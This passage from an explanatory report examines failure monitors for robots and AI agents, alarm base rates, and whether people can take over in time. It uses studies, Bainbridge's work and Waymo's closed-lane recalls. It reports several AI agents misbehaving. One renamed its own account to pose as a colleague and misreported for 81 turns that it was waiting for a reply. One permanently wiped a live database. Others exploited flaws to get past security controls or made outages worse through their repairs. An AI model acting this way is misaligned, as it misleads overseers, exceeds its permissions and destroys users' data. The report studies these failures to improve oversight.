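When the researchers changed the starting conditions on the real robots, for example by crumpling the towel and putting a blue spatula beside it, thresholds set from ordinary runs often failed. Some monitors flagged almost every run, including the successful ones. Setting new thresholds from successful runs under the new conditions helped, but an operator can do that only after discovering that conditions have changed and collecting enough of those runs. For the crumpled towel, the researchers had 13 runs to set the margin, fewer than the 19 that a 5 percent guarantee requires.

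*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor for larger robot models that follow written instructions. The monitor feeds the model's internal numbers into a small network, trained on both successes and failures, that produces a failure score. In the real-robot test, the researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks and kept three tasks out of the training data. The table compares SAFE's AUROC with that of other methods.

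| Method | Simulation, known tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, known tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest stored examples | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| FAIL-Detect's noise score, adapted | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Spread among ten actions sampled from one model | 0.71 | 0.71 | not tested | not tested |
| SAFE | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

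In simulation, simple distance did as well as SAFE on known tasks. On the real robot, every tested method lost much of its accuracy on new tasks, and the adapted FAIL-Detect score was close to guessing. In three of the five test settings, SAFE's false alarm rate also exceeded the limit that conformal prediction was supposed to guarantee. The SAFE paper attributes this to calibrating the threshold on known tasks and then applying it to new ones.

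With one robot model, SAFE predicted 40 percent of the failures after the first time step. Such an early alarm could save time, but it may reflect which tasks or starting positions usually end badly, since the robot has not yet made a mistake to detect. The early confidence of Hathidara's trained agents reflected the same thing.

### The gap between expected and observed results

Experts notice trouble when an expected event fails to happen, and a monitor can make the same comparison. At each step, it predicts the next observation and measures the difference:

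surprise at time *t* = ‖ observed<sub>*t*</sub> − predicted<sub>*t*</sub> ‖

The surgical robot study applies this idea with a world model, a network that learns how a scene normally changes as the robot moves. If a needle slipped from the gripper, for instance, the camera image would differ from the predicted one. The method needs good predictions and misses any mistake whose immediate result looks normal.

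The FAIL-Detect paper also tested STAC, a method that compares the robot's current plan with the one it made a moment earlier. STAC sampled 256 possible plans at every step, which took 1.45 seconds, compared with about 0.04 seconds for FAIL-Detect's noise score. It usually raised the alarm only after a successful run would have finished. STAC also checks only whether the robot's plans are consistent, so a robot that steadily follows a wrong plan could go undetected.

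For an agent that works with text and tools, the expected result can be written down with a deadline. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent instead renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited. For 81 turns it reported that it was still expecting a reply. A rule that an answer should arrive within five turns would have exposed the problem early, although not before the agent had renamed the account.

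The same researchers had Claude, an AI model, examine each of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The typical error occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, a message or observation contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or a tool flagged some deviation in 31 percent of the runs, but no response removed the resulting error.

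These figures suggest that many failures leave evidence a monitor could use. They probably overstate how easy the evidence is to recognise, because Claude knew that every run had failed. The study did not examine successful runs, which may also contain apparent contradictions, so it can't show how many false alarms such a monitor would raise.

Checking results can catch false matches that a check on inputs would miss. If the tenant presses reset and still has no hot water, the boiler explanation is doubtful, even if the message looked ordinary. To find this out, the association would have to ask the tenant instead of treating a closed request as a success. A misleading result can also pass the check, as when the shuddering stopped at Kegworth after the pilots throttled back the wrong engine.

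Before taking an irreversible action, an agent has to compare what it expects with what it finds. An agent about to wipe what it believes is a test database could predict that the database contains no customer orders from the past hour, then check. If it finds some, it should stop. This test works because only the live database would contain such recent orders, even if the test copy had the same name and layout.

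### Departures from the usual course

A monitor can also compare a run with earlier successes at the same task. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed 22 models that each attempted 108 office and software tasks, in most cases three times. For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under examination. A run's score is its Jaccard similarity to that list:

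similarity = |*T* ∩ *C*| / |*T* ∪ *C*|

*T* is the set of tools the run used and *C* is the usual set. The numerator is the number of tools in both sets, and the denominator is the number of different tools in the two sets combined. One task was to create a milestone in a software project, and its three usual tools fetched a data file, wrote a file and declared the task done. A run that used two of these and two others would score 2/5, or 0.4.

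On that task, one run of the model GLM-4.6 succeeded in six steps. A second run made the same first five choices, then fetched a web page in a different format. It made another 32 unusual calls and never wrote the file.

Most differences were much smaller. Lee compared successes and failures by the same model on the same task, in 488 model-and-task pairs. Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average, and they were closer to the usual tools than the failed runs in only 60 percent of pairs. Halfway through the runs, the difference was not detectable, and three quarters of the way through, the difference was just 0.015. After an unusual call, however, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual.

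Lee estimates that restarting the lowest-scoring third of runs at the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate from 44.9 to 53.7 percent. Lee did not test this experimentally, and the calculation assumes that restarted runs would follow the usual tools as closely as successful ones do. The sample also excluded the 65 percent of model-and-task pairs in which all three runs failed, where another attempt might well fail too. In practice, a monitor can't determine when a live run is three quarters complete.

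Lee concludes that straying from the usual tools causes failure, but an agent already in difficulty might also turn to unusual tools. A monitor could use the signal in either case. The larger problem is that an agent can follow the usual course perfectly in the wrong situation. An agent that takes every normal step for a boiler reset would score 1.0 even if the tenant it is advising has a heat pump. The monitor would also have raised an alarm about the crew of United 232, who were right to steer with their engines.

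Repeated actions are easier to interpret. *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model* (2026) notes that a monitor can often detect repeated invalid commands and loops between equivalent states without understanding the task. *TrajAD* (2026) adds that actions can each look sensible while accomplishing little together, so a monitor has to examine the whole run. A single repetition is weak evidence of a problem, however. Lee found that agents retried a failed tool after about 47 percent of errors, whether or not the run eventually succeeded.

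Software can also block impossible actions. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) examines a small web agent that tried to use nonexistent page elements in about a third of its 2,071 actions. These elements were often controls, such as "Search", that suited the agent's plan. A classifier that read the model's internal numbers predicted such errors with an AUROC of 0.80 before the agent had written anything. But the researchers had given the agent a list of every available action, so checking its choice against that list would have caught every such error. This check should also keep working when conditions change, whereas the researchers warn that classifiers of this kind may not.

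### Why most alarms can be wrong

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms if unfamiliar situations are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps and 50 of them involve an unfamiliar situation. A monitor that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest would raise 45 correct alarms and about 500 false ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar steps | 45 | 5 | 50 |
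| Other steps | about 498 | about 9,452 | 9,950 |
| Total | about 543 | about 9,457 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 543 alarms are right, or about one in 12. *SAFE* describes an alarm at a 5 percent false-alarm rate as a failure declared with "nominal confidence" of 95 percent, which is easy to misread as the chance that the alarm is correct. The 95 percent is the share of successful runs that raise no alarm. The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on how common failures are. For half the alarms in the example to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.45 percent.

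Test results can hide this problem. The surgical robot study tested its monitors on 320 failures and 80 successes, a mix that is useful for studying failures but very different from routine work. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 for its monitor on artificial test runs. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of problems caught, so it depends on how common problems are in the test. The monitor in the example would score 0.92 if half the steps were unfamiliar, but with one unfamiliar step in 200 it scores only 0.15.

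A second check can remove some false alarms. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes a robot monitor that first flags anything unusual, then uses another AI model to discard harmless oddities. In the example, suppose a second check kept 90 percent of the correct alarms and 10 percent of the false ones. About 90 alarms would remain, and 45 percent of them would be correct, but missed cases would rise from five to nine or ten. The second check would remove fewer false alarms if it tended to make the same mistakes as the first.

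Some correct alarms need no action because the agent fixes its own error. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that used websites and desktop programs, and found that the agents fixed 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. They fixed 55 percent of errors on desktop and browser tasks but only 33 percent in a separate set of web tasks. Waiting is therefore reasonable when the agent can still undo its mistake.

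The five missed steps may matter more than the 498 false alarms. If five of the 50 unfamiliar situations look ordinary, a monitor could miss all five and still have a detection rate of 90 percent. Randomly inspecting the steps without an alarm would seldom find the missed ones, because only about one in 1,900 of those steps is unfamiliar.

### A checklist for operators

1. Set limits on operating conditions before the agent starts work, and have ordinary software enforce them using records the agent can't edit. The housing association could allow a reset recommendation only where its property records list a gas boiler. Claude's review for Wang and colleagues judged that conditions fixed in advance, independent review and fresh checks of the agent's beliefs would have covered most of the failures they studied, although nobody tested this by rerunning the tasks.

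2. Before any irreversible action, require an observation that would come out differently if the agent had misread the situation. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs in that study.

3. Record the expected result of each important step and a deadline for it. The agent that waited 81 turns for Alex Turner had no such deadline.

4. Reject actions that aren't available, and stop loops after a fixed number of repetitions. The web agent's invented buttons show the value of a plain list, and Lee's figure of 47 percent is a reason not to stop at the first retry.

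5. Use distance and disagreement to find strange inputs, but don't treat a low score as permission to proceed. The network that had learned about cats gave dogs almost the same internal numbers. Paired cases like those in MedEinst would show how much a monitor misses.

6. Test the monitor on kinds of task that were absent from its training. On the real robot, *SAFE* reports that this lowered the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.64.

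7. When conditions change, collect new successful runs and reset the threshold. A guaranteed false-alarm rate of 5 percent requires at least 19 of them, and old thresholds made some of Xu and colleagues' monitors flag nearly everything.

8. Estimate the number of alarms from the expected rate of unfamiliar situations, not from the mix in a test set. In the example above, someone would have to review 543 alarms to find 45 real cases.

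9. Follow up on results even when there was no alarm, starting with cases that people reopened, reversed or paid somebody else to fix. Those are more likely to include the ordinary-looking failures than a random sample is.

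## Whether a person can take over in time

An alarm prevents harm only if someone then responds correctly. A popular plan is to let agents handle routine work and pass anything new to a person. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes Boris Tane, who has started a company based on a strong version of this plan for on-call work, in which software engineers take turns responding when a service fails. Tane wants agents to answer every alert, fix what they can, and call a person only for something "genuinely novel, with the evidence already assembled".

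The plan has much in its favour. An agent can start work within seconds at any hour, and engineers who sleep through trivial faults are fresher for serious ones. Staff can also give each hard case more attention. Suppose the housing association receives 1,000 repair requests a week and one employee has 40 hours to check them, or 2.4 minutes per request. If the agent settles 980 and passes on 20, she has two hours for each of the 20.

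But the agent has to pass the right 20 cases to the employee, and a heat pump fault that looks like a boiler fault would probably be among the 980 it handles itself. The employee also has to be good at the hard cases after she has stopped doing the easy ones.

### What automation leaves for people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge doubted that people could take over in time. Her 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, discussed operators who supervised automated industrial plants. Designers automated whatever they knew how to automate and left the operator with the rest, including watching the machinery and taking over when it failed.

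Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automated plant may control it like a beginner. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is wrong and the plant needs unusual actions, which require more skill than normal operation. The first supervisors of an automated plant can draw on what they learned running it by hand, but their successors never had that practice.

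Watching doesn't replace it. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. She also notes that plant operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over in an emergency gets no such time. A takeover works only if:

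time to notice + time to reach a person + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is done

In a housing office, a person might need an hour to take over and have several days to do it. On a freeway, a car at 65 miles per hour covers about 95 feet every second.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in and so get little practice. In her short paper, she argues from other people's studies and does not measure how often takeovers fail. Her argument fits the copilots of Air France 447, who suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude without having trained for it. It applies less well to supervisors who still do similar work elsewhere in their job.

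### When agents make an outage worse

Hochstein, who writes about software failures, makes an objection to Tane's plan that belongs to the same tradition as Bainbridge's work, although he does not mention her. He compares on-call agents to the automatic controls of a plant. Under Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control systems, a controller must be more complex to handle more kinds of situation. The complexity of AI agents might let them deal with many different faults, but it also makes their behaviour hard for people to predict.

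Hochstein expects agents to fix many incidents, but he worries about the ones they can't fix. Tane assumes that an agent will then call a person, whereas Hochstein fears that it will keep trying, and that people will join only after its repairs have made things worse. Those people would have to understand both the original fault and the agents' changes, perhaps while the agents were still making more.

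Suppose a faulty update slows down a shop's website. The agent attributes the slowness to heavy traffic, its usual cause, and adds servers. Each new server opens more connections to the database, until the database refuses all connections. An engineer who joins at this point sees a database failure, two steps away from the update that caused it.

Hochstein's evidence for this forecast is indirect. He cites a conference talk about security incidents at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents exploited previously unknown software flaws to get past security controls. The incidents show that agents can pursue a goal in ways no colleague would expect, but they don't show how often agents would worsen an outage.

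A company could reduce some of the danger by making agents stop after one failed repair and giving engineers a single switch that cancels the agents' permissions. The evidence that Tane wants agents to assemble creates a less obvious problem: if an agent has misread the fault, its summary will probably support the misreading, and the engineer may start with the same wrong idea. It would be safer for the engineer to first read a plain log of what the agent changed and when.

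### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's driverless cars already work under a similar arrangement, and in 2026 they repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. The chronology below combines Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026), with Rivers's account of the later recall (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

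| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Phoenix: six incidents in which cars passed ramp closure signs and entered construction zones |
| May 18 | San Francisco Bay Area: seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo updated the software and began to resume freeway service on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
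| November 9 | Three more closed-lane incidents |
| November 11 | California barred Waymo from its freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo filed a recall covering 4,488 cars, with no finished fix |

According to the filing, the spring incidents happened because the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), passenger Elliot Slade describes such a ride in May. His car first tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones and "sped up straight away", while a highway patrol car followed and someone in it shouted at the Waymo to stop. A car can usually speed up safely in an empty lane, so a learned pattern may have contributed, but Slade could not see what the software had detected.

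Waymo meant its June update to help cars recognise construction zones better and slow down if they might be in one. On November 5, three cars still entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo has said less about what went wrong this time. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports only that, in unusual circumstances, a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. The company reported no collisions or injuries.

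Remote staff could do little about a car that did not ask for help. They do not continuously watch the cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026). A car sends a question, an assistant answers, and the car can accept or reject the advice. About 70 assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Only a special team in the United States could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The June changes let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a construction zone, but the filing does not explain how, and it is unclear what they did in November.

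If a car's software classifies a closed lane as open, nothing prompts it to send a question to a remote assistant. Even if it did, the answer might come too late. If the assistant needs ten seconds to understand the scene, a car at 65 miles per hour travels almost 1,000 feet in the meantime. The typical signal delay of 0.15 to 0.25 seconds each way adds only 14 to 24 feet each way.

California's motor vehicle regulator called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the regulator reached this view partly because earlier corrective measures had failed. Before it lifts the ban, the regulator wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to the article. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets but continued to carry passengers on city streets.

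### Rare failures and average safety

On average, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do. Waymo reports 0.67 per million driverless miles through June 2026, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, or about 841 fewer crashes over 271 million miles. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The study found 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind that drivers must report to police, although the rate in Austin was higher than for human drivers.

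By a rough calculation based on February's pace of four million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 23 million miles between October 1 and November 9. At Waymo's average rates, it would have had about 15 injury crashes over that distance, compared with 86 for human drivers. The 11 closed-lane incidents in the same period caused no injuries. Taking every Waymo off the road would therefore probably have led to more injuries than it prevented.

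However, the averages are a poor defence of the freeway service. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and crash statistics don't include a car that drives past a road crew without hitting anyone. The failures also come in clusters because the cars share software, whereas one human driver misreading the cones doesn't make the next more likely to do so. Seven cars entered lanes under construction on a single day in May. California could ban freeway driving separately, which would remove this risk and keep the benefit on city streets.

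### Halting, asking, retreating and undoing

When a monitor interrupts an agent, the simplest response is to halt. This works well for an agent that pays invoices, since a late payment seldom does much damage, but halting can be dangerous on a road. If fire engines arrive in a narrow street and a driverless car stops because it does not recognise the scene, the car may block the crew's way to the fire. Under California's rules, officials can close an emergency area to driverless cars, and any car already inside must leave, as Sierra Daily News reports. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* adds that officials can ask for this to happen within two minutes.

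An agent that stops also has to recognise when it may continue. In September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had folded in its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Asking a person helps only if the answer is right. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven driverless vehicle companies, says federal investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. None of the companies would disclose how often their remote staff step in, so outsiders can't calculate how often the advice is wrong.

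Many driverless cars pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. Markey's report points out that this assumes the car can find a safe place without help. Slowing down may not be enough either. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads, Waymo's cars sometimes slowed but did not stop for a lane that might be too flooded to cross. A software agent can often return to a safer state by restoring the previous version of a program, though this may not repair data that the faulty version changed.

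Reversible steps give people the most time to take over. Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and permanently wiped it. If the tool it used had only disconnected the database and deleted it a week later, users would soon have complained about the outage, and somebody could have reconnected the data. The tool has to enforce the delay, because an agent that misreads its situation may also misjudge which actions it can undo. This approach can't protect a road worker from a car at full speed, because a collision can't be delayed or undone in the same way.

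### Keeping people able to step in

Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise in a simulator if that was impractical. She warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. In a study by Casner and his co-authors, pilots handled expected emergencies well but unexpected versions of them less well, which suggests that some drills should come without warning.

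The housing association could let its employee decide some ordinary requests without seeing the agent's recommendation, which would keep her in practice. It could also plant a few test cases, such as a heat pump fault for which the agent confidently recommends a boiler reset, and count how many she corrects to see whether her review catches the failures that matter.

She also needs a manageable number of alarms. At five minutes each, the 543 alarms in the earlier example of 10,000 steps would take her 45 hours to review, more than her working week. The second check, which left about 90 alarms, would reduce this to seven and a half hours. Too few alarms could also be a problem, because she would lose practice and have little reason to stay alert. *Automation and Human Factors*, guidance from the World Road Association (PIARC), recommends keeping users neither overloaded nor bored, but does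 not specify a number of alarms.

There is much less evidence about people who supervise AI agents than about pilots. It is not clear how long an engineer needs to understand an agent's half-finished repair, how quickly the necessary skills fade, or how many alarms a reviewer can handle before approving them without reading. A company could study the first question with simulated outages. One group of engineers would start with the original fault, a second would take over after an agent had tried and failed to fix it, and a third would take over at the same point with the agent's summary. Comparing how long each group took to reach the right diagnosis would show how much the failed repairs delayed it and whether the summary helped or misled the engineers.
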